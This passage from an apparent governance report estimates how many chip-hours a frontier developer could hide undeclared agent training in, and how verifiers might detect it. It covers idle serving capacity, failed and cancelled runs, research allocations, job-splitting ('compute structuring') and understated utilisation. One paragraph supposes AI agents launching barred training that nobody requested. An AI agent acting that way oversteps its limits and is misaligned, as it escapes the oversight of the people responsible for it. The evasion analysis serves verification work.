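One objection to all these estimates is that developers are too short of compute to leave much of it unused. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarises an estimate that the number of tokens the world can serve grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. The estimate comes from an informal commentary, with the caveat that supply and demand are difficult to compare directly. Prices also suggest a shortage. According to Epoch AI, the price of a GPU-hour rose about 30% in the first months of 2026, and companies with spare chips could rent them out rather than leave them idle.

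The objection is strong against a claim that a frontier developer leaves a large share of its chips idle. In early 2025, DeepSeek was already using its servers for other work at night, and it offered users a night-time discount, which encourages them to move work into the quiet hours. But a developer short of chips could still fill the gaps with undeclared work. The shortage also makes undeclared training more tempting, because extra chips are harder to get elsewhere.

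TechRadar's *'5% utilization is a math fail'* reports that Cast AI, which sells software for running computing clusters more efficiently, found average GPU utilisation of 5% in data from tens of thousands of clusters that companies run on the Amazon, Microsoft and Google clouds, before any optimisation. Cast AI has a commercial interest in the finding, and a typical customer of those clouds is very different from a frontier developer. One organisation in the same data reached 49% on its H200s, and the agent platform that Zheng and colleagues studied stayed above 60% even at night, so a frontier developer could not reasonably cite the 5% figure to explain its own missing hours.

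The same report suggests why shortage and waste can coexist. Companies that face long waits for new chips keep the ones they have, even if they don't need them yet. A frontier developer might also hold on to chips booked for its next large run.

### A range for the reference fleet

Both figures below assume that half of the reference fleet, or 500,000 chips, serves users. The first three rows rise or fall in proportion to that share.

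In the low case, all of the serving chips follow DeepSeek's load curve, and the developer uses 85% of the free hours for declared work and keeps no separate reserves. It also puts one 100,000-chip run on hold for two weeks and uses 85% of the hours this frees for declared work. The 85% figure comes from OpenAI's week in August.

In the high case, the developer declares no other use for any of the free hours. It keeps a fifth of the serving chips free in case it loses one of five sites, and 7.3% of the rest for surges, in line with the average forecasting error in *WarmServe*. Use of the remaining chips follows DeepSeek's curve. Holds on a 100,000-chip run total 50 days. This is the length of OpenAI's hold on its large run, counted from 20 July, plus the September pause.

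| Million chip-hours a year | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Daily trough | 121 | 599 |
| Surge reserve | 0 | 256 |
| Site-loss reserve | 0 | 876 |
| Runs on hold | 5 | 120 |
| Total | 126 (1.4% of the fleet) | 1,851 (21%) |

Nearly all of these chips could run a job immediately, unlike chips that are waiting for electricity. Even the low figure would be enough for eleven projects that each use 5,000 H100s for 90 days.

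A developer would find the high figure hard to defend without detailed records. At the $2 a chip-hour implied by DeepSeek's accounts, 1,851 million unused chip-hours would cost about $3.7 billion a year. A verifier could reasonably ask why the developer had neither reused the chips nor rented them out during a shortage.

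## Failed, cancelled and repeated runs

A developer can also attribute missing chip-hours to runs that produced nothing useful. Such runs occupy chips and draw power just as successful training does, so a verifier has to find out what the computation produced. A log entry marked "failed" is weak evidence that it produced nothing.

### How a run can end without a released model

Five different events can lie behind a run that never leads to a released model:

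| What happened | Usual entry in the job log | What is left | Chip-hours wasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash: a fault stops the run | Failed, or node failure | The latest checkpoint, if there is one | Work done since that checkpoint |
| Restart: the run resumes from a checkpoint | Requeued, or a new job | A run in progress | Restart time, plus the steps it repeats |
| Cancellation: the owner stops the run | Cancelled | Usually a checkpoint, sometimes a finished model | Often very few |
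| Abandonment: the results were poor | Cancelled or completed | A model the developer doesn't want | None, though the result disappointed |
| No release: the run finished and the developer kept the model | Completed | A finished model | None |

The work lost in a crash is the same work that the restarted run repeats, so a developer should count it only once.

The log entries come from the scheduler, the program that assigns jobs to chips. Kokolis, Kuchnik and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Reliability in Large-Scale Machine Learning Research Clusters*, list the ways a job can end in Slurm, a widely used scheduler. Slurm marks a job as "failed" if its program exits with an error code, and uses separate states for a faulty server, running out of memory, reaching a time limit and displacement by a more important job. None of these states shows whether a checkpoint survives. *Plenty of Room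 in the Middle* (2026), a study of 7,399 jobs on one cluster, notes that some users deliberately let a job reach its time limit because it has saved its progress.

Only crashes and restarts necessarily waste computation. In the other three cases, the chips did the work the owner asked for, and the developer can declare it like any other workload. A run trains the same model whether or not the developer releases it.

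### Work lost in a crash

A crash can come at any point between two checkpoints, so on average it destroys half an interval's work:

lost chip-hours per crash = chips × (half the checkpoint interval + restart time)

Kokolis and colleagues applied the first part of this formula to Meta's research clusters, where larger jobs typically saved a checkpoint every hour. They assumed that an interrupted job lost 30 minutes of work on each of its chips, or its whole runtime if that was shorter.

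Meta's Llama 3 run gives a larger example. *From Detection to Recovery* cites 419 interruptions over the 54 days, fewer than the 466 behind the estimates of spare chips. The run would then have stopped every 3.1 hours on average. Its 16,384 chips supplied 21.2 million chip-hours, and the checkpoint interval determines how many of them went into repeated work:

| Checkpoint interval | Repeated per crash | Repeated over 54 days | Share of the run |
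|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1,365 chip-hours | 0.6 million | 2.7% |
| 30 minutes | 4,096 chip-hours | 1.7 million | 8.1% |
| 1 hour | 8,192 chip-hours | 3.4 million | 16.2% |

If each restart took five minutes, that would add another 2.7% in every row.

Saving more often also wastes computing time if the chips have to wait while the software writes the checkpoint. Kokolis and colleagues cite a standard result that the best interval between saves is roughly √(2 × saving time × time between crashes). With a saving time of five minutes, the Llama 3 run should have saved every 43 minutes, and saving and repeating lost work together would have taken 23% of its time. With a saving time of 30 seconds, the best interval would be 14 minutes, and the total would fall to 7%.

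Developers can shorten the pauses for saving checkpoints. At Acme, a data center of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the training software copies the model into the server's ordinary memory, then writes that copy to storage while training continues. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reports that this cut the time spent on checkpoints by a factor of 3.6 to 58.7. A developer that claimed to lose a quarter of its training time to crashes should therefore have to show how long its saves take.

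Restart times vary even more. After faults in the links between chips, Acme's jobs took a median of 12 seconds to restart but an average of 96 minutes. In the early months, engineers restarted jobs by hand, including at night. The scheduler could have given the chips to another job during a long wait, so they were not necessarily idle.

A crashed job can also interrupt healthy ones when it restarts. On one of Meta's clusters, a 1,024-chip job failed and returned to the queue 35 times, displacing other jobs 548 times. Kokolis and colleagues estimate that such interruptions accounted for 16% of the work lost to hardware failures on that cluster.

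The formula overstates the loss if the rest of a job can keep training while one part recovers. Salpekar and colleagues developed a system that allows this because they found it unfeasible to stop and restart all the chips in a job of about 100,000. A developer using such a system could not fairly claim to have lost half an interval's work on every chip.

### What five sets of records measured

Five published studies report how much GPU time went to jobs that failed or that their owners cancelled. The studies of Microsoft's Philly and SenseTime's Helios clusters are now mainly of historical interest, because their records date from before large language models made up most of the work on such clusters.

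| Cluster | Chips | Period | Share of GPU time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philly (Microsoft) | About 2,500 | October–December 2017 | Failed: 18%, or over a third in a later analysis; cancelled: 38% |
| Helios (SenseTime) | 6,416 | April–September 2020 | Failed: 9.3% |
| Acme (Shanghai AI Laboratory) | 4,704 | March–August 2023 | Failed: about 10%; cancelled: over 60% |
| RSC-1 (Meta) | About 16,000 | 11 months, 2023–2024 | In jobs that a hardware failure hit: 19% |
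| SAKURAONE (SAKURA internet) | 800 | December 2024–March 2025 | Failed: 0.3%; cancelled: 73.5% |

The two figures for Philly come from nearly the same records. *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2019) counted 96,260 jobs and found that unsuccessful ones used 17.76% of GPU time. *Characterization and Prediction of Deep Learning Workloads in Large-Scale GPU Datacenters* (Hu, Sun and colleagues, 2021) counted 103,467 jobs in the public version of the records and concluded that failed ones had wasted over a third of GPU time. Hu and colleagues don't explain the difference, but repeated attempts may account for part of it. Philly restarted failed jobs automatically, and Hu and colleagues note that a job's recorded duration includes every attempt. A developer could thus double its reported losses by counting them differently.

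### Why the shares range from 0.3% to over a third

Unlike the other figures, the Meta figure covers the entire runtime of every job that ended in a hardware failure, including work the job had already saved. Such failures hit only 0.2% of jobs, but those jobs were mostly large and took up 18.7% of the runtime. If a job runs on 16,384 chips for three weeks and then crashes, the figure includes all 8.3 million chip-hours, but with hourly checkpoints the crash destroys only about 8,200 on average, or 0.1%.

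The work lost at Meta was therefore much less than 19%. RSC-1 had 6.5 failures per 1,000 server-days, so a job on 4,096 chips would fail about every seven hours. With hourly checkpoints, it would repeat about 7% of its work. Most jobs on the cluster were smaller and would have lost a smaller share.

At the other clusters, the share of GPU time used by failed jobs depends heavily on when they fail. At SAKURAONE, a Japanese cluster used by a single language-model project, 16.9% of jobs failed but took only 0.3% of GPU time. Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta (2026), in *SAKURAONE*, infer that most failures came soon after the start. At Acme, about 40% of jobs failed and used about 10% of GPU resources. Programming errors often stopped a job within a minute, whereas hardware and network faults tended to stop large jobs that had been running for hours. These faults caused 11% of the failures but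 accounted for over 82% of the GPU time that failed jobs used.

Owners also cancel jobs for reasons other than failure. The SAKURAONE team couldn't tell in advance how many training steps a model would need, so they set a high maximum, watched the results and stopped the run when the model no longer improved. Successful runs of this kind normally end in cancellation. In Helios, owners cancelled roughly 70% of jobs on 64 or more chips, and Hu and colleagues write that jobs stopped after reaching a satisfactory accuracy "are still successful".

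Conversely, some cancelled jobs had really failed. Jobs at Acme sometimes stalled without an error message until their owner noticed and stopped them. Users at SAKURAONE also cancelled some jobs by hand because of hardware faults, so the 0.3% understates the effect of faults. A verifier could not take a normal failure rate from these studies and apply it to a frontier developer.

### Unfinished runs can leave usable models

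"Failed" and "cancelled" describe only how a job ended. A checkpoint may still hold the results of most of the computation the job did before then.

On the SAKURAONE cluster, cancelled jobs took 73.5% of GPU time, and large jobs, those on 17 or more servers, took 73.3%. These shares add up to more than 100%, so at least 46.8% of GPU time went to large jobs that their owners cancelled. Most large jobs were continued pre-training of existing models with 70 or 72 billion parameters, which was the project's main work. A verifier who dismissed cancelled jobs as waste would have missed much of this training.

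A run can be stopped without losing even the last few minutes of work. Acme's developers added a feature that saves the model's current state before a job ends.

### A run stopped at 95% of its planned length

Suppose a developer plans to train an agent on 5,000 H100s for 90 days, or 10.8 million chip-hours. The owner cancels the job after 85.5 days, so the log records no completed run, but the chips have already done 10.26 million chip-hours of training. If the developer saved checkpoints every hour, the cancellation would lose at most 5,000 chip-hours of that work, and the developer could finish the plan later with about 540,000 more.

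A run that fails or is cancelled may already have produced a model as good as the developer needs. Jeon and colleagues had records of the loss (the measure of error that training reduces) for about 2,500 jobs at Philly. Around 75% of the successful jobs came within 0.1% of their lowest loss in the first 40% of their training, and cancelled jobs were similar. These were small models from 2017, and a small difference in loss could matter more for an agent today. But in reinforcement learning the model attempts tasks throughout the run, so each checkpoint is an agent that someone could use.

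The planned length is also weak evidence, because the developer chooses it. If developers routinely set a high maximum, as at SAKURAONE, finishing a run that stopped at 95% might not have improved the model. A verifier should treat this run as 10.26 million chip-hours of completed agent training and apply the rule to it.

One long run can also appear in the log as many separate jobs, so Kokolis and colleagues group jobs that belong to the same training task into a "job run". To link these jobs, a verifier would need to know which checkpoint each one loaded when it started. Otherwise, 20 failed jobs of 540,000 chip-hours each could look like unrelated accidents even if together they made up the whole project.

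### Failure logs without checkpoints

If the developer shows detailed logs of a failed run but has deleted all its checkpoints, an inspector should not treat the missing checkpoints as a sign of cheating, because operators routinely have to delete old ones to free storage. SAKURAONE's designers, for example, planned for a 70-billion-parameter model that would save several terabytes of checkpoints every hour, and gave the cluster two petabytes of storage. Even at two terabytes per hourly checkpoint, the job would fill that storage in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks.

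But keeping only the last checkpoint of this run would take a thousandth of the storage. The developer would normally also want that checkpoint in case the run was worth resuming.

The verifier also can't confirm that no copy exists. The weights alone are much smaller than a full checkpoint, which also includes data needed only for further training. At two bytes per parameter, the precision that Acme used, the weights of a 70-billion-parameter model take 140 gigabytes. They would fit on one of the 7.68-terabyte drives inside each SAKURAONE server. A deletion record for the shared storage would not cover a copy there.

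Some honest failures never produce a checkpoint. On the Philly cluster, errors in saving the model accounted for 16% of the GPU time that failed attempts used. Presuming guilt whenever a checkpoint is missing would punish developers for such errors.

The logs can still show that a job ran, how long it held its chips and how it ended. The verifier can accept those hours as a declared use if other records support the developer's description of the training. Otherwise, the hours belong in the unaccounted remainder. If a checkpoint survives, the verifier could also repeat part of the run and compare the results.

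### Evidence that a failure was real

The best evidence of a hardware crash is a fault that a separate monitoring system recorded at the same time. Kokolis and colleagues attribute a failed job to hardware if an automatic check reported a fault in the last ten minutes of the job or within five minutes after it ended. Fewer than 1% of successful jobs coincided with a failed check, so a match is unlikely to be a coincidence. A verifier can conclude less from the absence of a match, because many hardware failures at Meta had no identified cause.

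How long the run lasted before it stopped also matters. At Acme, one common kind of programming error stopped jobs after a median of 18 seconds, whereas jobs that ended in a server failure had run for 21 hours on average. A simple coding mistake would therefore be a less plausible explanation for the end of a three-month run than a broken server. But some software faults appear late. Jobs at Acme that ended when the program feeding data to the chips failed had run for 26 hours on average.

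A genuine fault explains why a job stopped, but not whether the work survived. To find that out, a verifier has to look at what the developer did next. A developer who still wants the model will restart the run after an honest crash. If the developer stopped the run because of poor results, the logs should contain evidence of them, such as a sudden rise in the loss or low test scores, and the developer should have little use for the model in later jobs.

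If a supposedly failed run actually succeeded, other jobs will probably load its weights. For example, Acme's developers tested every checkpoint during pre-training on around 60 sets of problems. This testing took only 0.8% of GPU time on one of Acme's two clusters, so a verifier who looked only at large jobs would miss it. Records of which jobs opened which files could reveal it. A few tests after a failure are not suspicious, since the developer may want to know what went wrong. The developer would find it much harder to explain why a failed model was answering users or serving as the starting point for another run.

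### How many chip-hours these labels could cover

As in the estimate for demand peaks, half of the reference fleet serves users. The other 500,000 chips train models and run experiments, and supply 4.38 billion chip-hours a year. Both cases below assume crashes at the Llama 3 rate, five-minute restarts and saves that don't interrupt training.

In the low case, the developer runs jobs on 4,096 chips, saves every ten minutes, and declares every cancelled run as a use of compute. Failed jobs take 0.3% of the time, as at SAKURAONE. In the high case, jobs run on 16,384 chips and save every hour, and the verifier accepts every failed or cancelled job as waste. Failed jobs take 10% of the time and cancelled jobs take 60%, as at Acme, so the crash losses apply only to the remaining 30%.

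| Million chip-hours a year | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated work and restarts | 59 | 248 |
| Failed jobs | 13 | 438 |
| Cancelled jobs | 0 | 2,628 |
| Total | 72 (0.8% of the fleet) | 3,314 (38%) |

A developer could use an idle chip for something else, but a chip that spent an hour on a job that really failed has already used that hour. This kind of slack can therefore hide training only if the developer's account of it is false. Cancelled jobs make up nearly 80% of the high figure, and a verifier could remove most of that share by requiring the developer to declare the training done in each cancelled run.

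## Research clusters and experiments nobody itemises

A developer can declare every run, including cancelled ones, without telling a verifier much about what the runs were for. Much of its research uses research allocations, each a number of chip-hours that the company grants to a team or person for a period. The company may state the purpose of a grant loosely ("post-training research") or not at all.

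The chips in a research allocation are busy, and the work is normally legitimate. Power meter readings and job logs would look ordinary. The developer could declare all the hours as "experiments", leaving none unaccounted for, but the verifier still couldn't tell whether any of those experiments had trained an agent.

### How developers share out research chips

Companies commonly ration research chips with quotas, which limit how many chips a team can hold at once or how many chip-hours it can use in a month. When teams request more chips than are available, a priority queue determines whose jobs start first. A preemptible job runs on chips that nobody else needs at the moment. If a higher-priority job needs those chips, the scheduler stops the preemptible one, which can later continue from its latest checkpoint.

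None of this requires anyone to record what a job is for. A quota also may not show how much compute a team uses, because preemptible jobs can fall outside it. A team with a quota of 1,000 chips that runs preemptible jobs on another 1,000 for eight hours every night uses a third more chip-hours than its quota covers.

Knowing where a job runs doesn't help a verifier much either, because the same chips may both do research and serve customers. Anthropic's prospectus for its stock-market listing describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026). Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) cites a source who said that Anthropic schedules training around peak hours to reduce costs.

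Researchers also have good reason not to describe their work far in advance, since each experiment depends on the result of the last. Someone testing a new reinforcement learning method might start with maths problems on eight chips, move on to coding tasks, and then let the model use tools. A plan written in the first week would cover only the maths, even though the final step could be agent training. The researcher could easily describe all three steps afterwards, so a verifier would do better to ask for a short description of each job than for a detailed plan for the coming year.

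### How much compute goes to experiments

The most detailed public estimate of compute spending is for OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI based it on press reports of documents that OpenAI had shown to investors. The documents listed the year's compute expenses as $3 billion for training, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research. OpenAI's accounts spread research costs over "multiple years", so Epoch assumed two years and doubled the research figure to $2 billion. Adding the training costs gives $5 billion for research and development (R&D). The documents date from September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter are projections.

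Epoch then estimated the cost of the final training runs, which directly produced released models. For GPT-4.5, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The final runs cost about $500 million in total. The other $4.5 billion, about two-thirds of OpenAI's entire compute spending, went to experiments, synthetic data (training material that models generate), basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

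In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) repeated the exercise for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers that disclosed their R&D compute spending when they listed in Hong Kong.

| Developer and period | R&D compute spending | Final training runs | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 90.4% |
| Z.ai, July 2024–June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 87.7% |
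| MiniMax, October 2024–September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 77.4% |

These shares are uncertain. MiniMax's depends heavily on one model, Hailuo 02, whose training may have cost anything from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share for final runs falls to 12.2%. Z.ai disclosed only what it paid for outside computing services, so its total R&D compute was probably larger than estimated and the share for final runs smaller. The method also requires a guess at how efficiently the chips ran, measured as model FLOP utilisation (MFU). For reinforcement learning, Denain and Wu assume an MFU of 5% to 20% in the main text of their article but 1% to 10% in the appendix. The lower range would raise the estimated cost of those runs.

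Denain and Wu stress that they measured spending rather than operations. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently because of debugging, failed jobs and waits between runs. Spending is the more useful measure for estimating slack, because slack is counted in chip-hours.

A verifier could not use these shares to decide how much experimentation is normal. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments because they can learn from the leaders. MiniMax fits that prediction, but Z.ai does not. Because there are only three companies to compare against, a developer that attributed 80% or 90% of its R&D compute to unnamed experiments would not stand out.

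More recent figures don't separate final runs from experiments:

- OpenAI's R&D spending was on course to reach about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) reports that the company's compute was split roughly evenly between R&D and inference that year.
- Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training its models in 2025 and about $2.7 billion on inference. Epoch AI took these figures from press reports of the company's projections in December.
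- In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion, or 66%, went to training, research and the company's own use of its models.

At companies with other businesses, it is unclear even what counts as AI research. Epoch AI is unsure how much of Google DeepMind's research supports Google's core business, such as recommending advertisements.

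Developers' spending controls would not necessarily reveal undeclared agent training. Compute is Anthropic's biggest expense, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books on what it costs* (2026), and researchers have to compete for scarce chips. At $2 a chip-hour, using 5,000 H100s for 90 days would cost $21.6 million, so a senior manager would probably have to approve it. But that is only 0.5% of the $4.5 billion that OpenAI spent on R&D other than final runs, and managers deciding whether an experiment is worth its cost have no particular reason to record whether it would count as agent training. If the company itself wanted to break the rule, its managers would approve the project.

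### Many small jobs, one large project

A large project doesn't have to appear in the records as a large job. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, examine "compute structuring", in which a developer splits or modifies its computing jobs to avoid regulation. They compare it to splitting a large bank transaction into smaller ones that fall below a reporting limit. It can take several forms:

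- **Sequential jobs.** Each job starts from the partly trained weights that the previous one left.
- **Parallel jobs.** Several jobs train copies of the same model at the same time and periodically exchange updates.
- **Masking.** A training job imitates other work, such as answering users or forecasting the weather.

In a research cluster, a developer would have little need for masking, because many permitted experiments also train models.

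Suppose a developer divides the 90-day project on 5,000 H100s into 90 one-day jobs, each starting from the previous day's checkpoint. Each job uses 120,000 chip-hours, and together they use the same 10.8 million as a single run.

Seferis and Fist propose that cloud providers look for such splits using measurements that many of them already collect. For every job, the provider would record the total number of operations, the number per second, and the speed at which servers exchange data. It would flag the job as potential training if any of these measurements exceeded a threshold. The provider would then add up a customer's flagged jobs that run one after another, or that run at the same time and exchange a lot of data. An inspector would investigate if the combined total or rate passed a limit.

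Splitting a training job doesn't reduce the total operations it needs, and masking can add activity but can't remove those operations. Seferis and Fist assume a developer wants to finish a frontier model within about 18 months. They would set the rate limit low enough that training under it would take at least three or four years, by which time the model would be out of date.

The paper concludes that detection is probably feasible and practical, but it bases this on assumptions about cloud providers and does not test the method on real job records. It also says the method could fail if developers learned to train parts of a model almost independently and combine them at the end, because the jobs would exchange too little data for a provider to link them. Early experiments had reduced communication about 500-fold, but with only four servers of eight chips each.

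The method would work less well for agent training in a frontier developer's research cluster. Seferis and Fist's example is a 2023 US executive order, since revoked, that required developers to report training runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. Even if all 5,000 H100s ran at their full 8-bit rating, the 90 jobs would perform only 7.7 × 10²⁵ operations in total, which is below that threshold.

The limit on the rate would catch them, but it would also flag a frontier developer's ordinary research every day of the year. Performing 10²⁶ operations over three years takes about 530 H100s at their full rating, so a project on 5,000 would far exceed the limit, as would ordinary research, which may occupy hundreds of thousands of chips. The inspector would still have to find the 90 related jobs among all the others.

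A smaller project might not reach either limit. The agentic-coding run in *Correctness vs Efficiency* used 4,100 chip-hours. At the chips' full rated speed, that is roughly 2.9 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of the executive order's threshold.

Seferis and Fist also assume that providers won't collect a job's code, data or settings, because that would violate the customer's privacy. Those details distinguish agent training from other training. They cite a proposal for hardware that could confirm such details without revealing them. Its proponents estimate that building it into chips and servers would take two to four years. In the meantime, a verifier could link the jobs by their checkpoints, as with the restarts of a failed run.

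### Cryptocurrency mining on research supercomputers

Researchers have sometimes used their institutions' supercomputers for private purposes. The best-documented cases involve cryptocurrency mining, which earns digital coins by performing large numbers of calculations. Like undeclared training, mining can run on ordinary research machines under an authorised user's account.

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) Office of Inspector General's *OIG Semiannual Report March 2014* (2014) describes a researcher who used more than $150,000 worth of computing on NSF-funded supercomputers at two universities to mine bitcoins worth $8,000 to $10,000. The office investigated after receiving reports, but does not say who made them. The researcher claimed to be testing the computers, but both universities found that he had no authorisation for such tests and that he may have tried to conceal his activity,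 for example by reaching one supercomputer through a mirror site in Europe. He lost access to all NSF-funded supercomputers, and the NSF suspended him government-wide.

Also in 2014, someone mined dogecoin, another digital currency, on Harvard's Odyssey cluster, which had 14,000 processor cores (insideHPC, *Harvard Supercomputer Highjacked to Mine Cryptocurrency*, 2014). The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Research Computing Resources Misused for 'Dogecoin' Mining Operation* quotes an internal email saying that the operation was "consuming significant resources" for a mining contest. The university permanently barred the person from its research computers. Officials declined to comment, and the article doesn't explain how they noticed the mining, though its heavy use of the cluster may have drawn their attention.

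The third case was at a nuclear research centre in Sarov, a closed city in Russia. Three employees mined bitcoins there between May and September 2017, mostly at night and on unused computers. The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Scientist Jailed for Mining Bitcoins at Secret Lab* (2019) puts the damage at $17,700. One employee was sentenced to three years and three months in prison, another received a suspended sentence, and the third was fined. The centre's press service called the mining an "unsanctioned attempt to use computer facilities for private purposes" (Morris, Fortune, 2018). According to Nextgov's *Russian Nuclear Scientists Were Arrested for Using a Supercomputer to Mine Bitcoin* (2018), the engineers were caught after they connected the normally offline supercomputer to the internet.

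That clue would probably be missing if a developer trained an agent in secret. Miners have to communicate with the currency's network to collect their coins, but a developer can train an agent entirely inside a data center, with simulated websites and tools. Even if the training used the internet, the connection would look normal in a company whose permitted models also use it.

The miners were also acting against their employers or hosts, who had good reason to stop them once they knew. But if a developer's management ordered the barred training, the cluster's administrators would see an approved project. They would have no misuse of company property to investigate, though some might recognise the training as a violation and report it.

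The American case suggests that records of purpose are useful. The researcher plausibly claimed to be running tests, but the universities could reject the claim because they knew they had not authorised any. A verifier could not reject a similar claim about an allocation labelled "post-training research", because that label would cover much agent training.

The three cases don't show how likely an institution is to notice misuse, because people who mined without being caught left no public record. The amounts were small by the standards of frontier AI. At $2 a chip-hour, $150,000 would now rent 75,000 H100-hours, which is 0.0009% of the reference fleet's annual supply but enough for 18 runs the size of the agentic-coding run.

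### Experiments that AI agents start

In 2026, AI agents write much of the code for experiments and can also launch them. Anthropic reported about 30,000 agents running at once on its most-used internal research platform. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* summarises a finding that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at outside customers' prices, has recently been doubling roughly every month. Both figures measure use of the agents themselves, so they don't show how many chips the agents' experiments use.

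The person listed as a job's owner in a log may never have seen the job. One researcher can supervise many agents, and an agent can start other agents for parts of a task. If each of Anthropic's 30,000 agents launched one experiment a day, they would launch about 11 million a year. Reviewing each one for a minute would take roughly 100 people working full time.

Agents could also improve the record, because they work from written instructions and usually produce a written plan, while a human researcher may never write down why an experiment seemed worth trying. If the developer keeps these texts, a verifier can search them, though they may be vague or wrong. For example, an instruction to "improve the score on this test" leaves the method open, and an agent might decide to train a model to use tools over many steps. The developer could then have carried out barred training that no employee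 had asked for.

In such a case, the person named in the log could honestly deny knowing about it. A verifier should therefore classify a job by what it did, including which model it trained and on what tasks, and treat the stated purpose as supporting evidence.

### Chip-hours without a recorded purpose

No public study appears to measure how much research a frontier developer could itemise. The range below again assumes half the reference fleet serves users, which leaves 4,380 million chip-hours a year for training and research.

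The low case uses MiniMax's share for final training runs and assumes that the developer's records reliably describe all but 6% of the remaining hours. The 6% figure is the error that Dean and Larsen think robust auditing could achieve. The high case uses OpenAI's share for final runs and assumes that the developer itemises nothing else.

| Million chip-hours a year | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | 990 | 420 |
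| Experiments and other research | 3,390 | 3,960 |
| Part without a recorded purpose | 203 (2.3% of the fleet) | 3,960 (45%) |

Tom's Hardware estimates that research takes 66% of Anthropic's fleet, but that share includes staff use of finished models. If the same share applied here, both totals would be about a third higher. Adding the high figure to the one for failed and cancelled runs would count some compute twice, because many of those runs were experiments and both figures draw on the same 500,000 chips.

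A developer could not devote all of these hours to barred training without giving up its other research, but it would need only 0.3% of them in either case to run 5,000 H100s for 90 days (10.8 million chip-hours). Its other teams might hardly notice the loss.

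## Chips that are running but doing little work

A permitted job can hold more chips than it needs. All the chips are switched on, and the job log lists an owner and a purpose, but the job performs only a fraction of the operations the chips could perform. If a developer can run the job more efficiently than it declares, the developer has efficiency slack, which is the chip-hours that the declaration covers but the job doesn't need.

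Suppose a developer declares a training job on 10,000 chips at a model FLOP utilisation (MFU) of 25%. At 40%, the same job would need only 10,000 × 25 ÷ 40 = 6,250 chips, which frees 3,750. Over 90 days those 3,750 chips would supply 8.1 million chip-hours, three-quarters of what 5,000 H100s supply in that time. The lower the declared figure, the more chips the developer can free:

| Declared MFU | Chips needed at 40% | Chips freed |
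|---|---|---|
| 35% | 8,750 | 1,250 |
| 25% | 6,250 | 3,750 |
| 11% | 2,750 | 7,250 |

A developer whose job really runs at 25% needs all 10,000 chips for it. Efficiency slack can therefore hide training only if the declared figure is too low, so a verifier has to find out how fast the job could have run.

### Why honest jobs run slowly

Slow storage can keep chips waiting for training data, according to Uptime Institute (2025), a data center research organisation. The model's software design matters most, including how many examples it processes at once and which number format it uses.

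MFU also depends on which number format's rating is used to calculate it. An H100's rating for 16-bit arithmetic is half its 8-bit rating, so the same job can have an MFU of 40% using the 16-bit rating and 20% using the 8-bit rating. If a declaration doesn't state which rating was used, an efficient job could look inefficient.

Low utilization figures are most plausible for reinforcement learning, for which Denain and Wu's assumed ranges went as low as 1%. If a developer declared 5% utilization for a permitted reinforcement-learning job, a verifier could not dismiss the figure as absurd. But if the job actually ran at 20%, it would need only a quarter of the chips, and the other three-quarters would be free.

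### xAI's 11%

A frontier developer can use its chips very inefficiently without hiding anything. In 2026, xAI's new president, Michael Nicolls, told staff in a memo that the training performance of the company's compute was "embarrassingly low". He planned to improve it significantly within two months, according to Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO*.

That article gives no percentage. *XAI Shows How Hard It Is to Use a Lot of GPUs at Once*, in The Information, is the source of the number. It reported that xAI had around 500,000 Nvidia GPUs, with a recent MFU of around 11%. Its source was a person who had seen the data in an internal memo. A researcher at a rival company called 11% appallingly low, but said most of xAI's competitors found it difficult to exceed 40%.

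A one-paragraph summary of The Information's reporting, *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* (2026), adds that "some teams" reran completed tests to report better usage figures. The summary doesn't name the teams' company, and Business Insider's article doesn't mention the practice, so the summary is weak evidence that xAI's staff did it.

Because of reruns, a verifier at any company could not treat high utilisation as proof of useful work. Chips perform operations and draw power during a rerun, so utilisation rises even though the developer learns nothing new.

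The 11% is MFU, which measures operations rather than occupied chips, so every chip could have been running a job all day at that rate. Some outlets misread it as the share of chips in use. Wccftech's *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs* equated it with about 60,000 working GPUs out of more than half a million, which would mean 89% of the chips were idle. By the same reasoning, a competitor at 40% MFU would have 60% of its chips idle.

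Some of xAI's chips may still have been idle at times. The Information explains that training often comes in bursts, with quieter periods while researchers study the results. If xAI averaged over its whole fleet, 27.5% of the chips running at 40% MFU, with the rest idle, would also give 11%. A verifier couldn't tell from the published MFU alone whether all the chips were running at low utilization or some were idle, and would also need to know how many were occupied.

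### The leases to Anthropic and Google

In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, xAI's first data center in Memphis. The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure* gives its size as roughly 220,000 GPUs and more than 300 megawatts. The full contract covers about 325,000 GPUs across Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month, according to Measured AI's *xAI's Colossus Cluster*. In June, Google agreed to rent about 110,000 GPUs for $920 million a month from October, with a right to withdraw if the chips were not delivered on time. Together, the contracts cover more than half of the roughly 770,000 GPUs at xAI's three Colossus sites.

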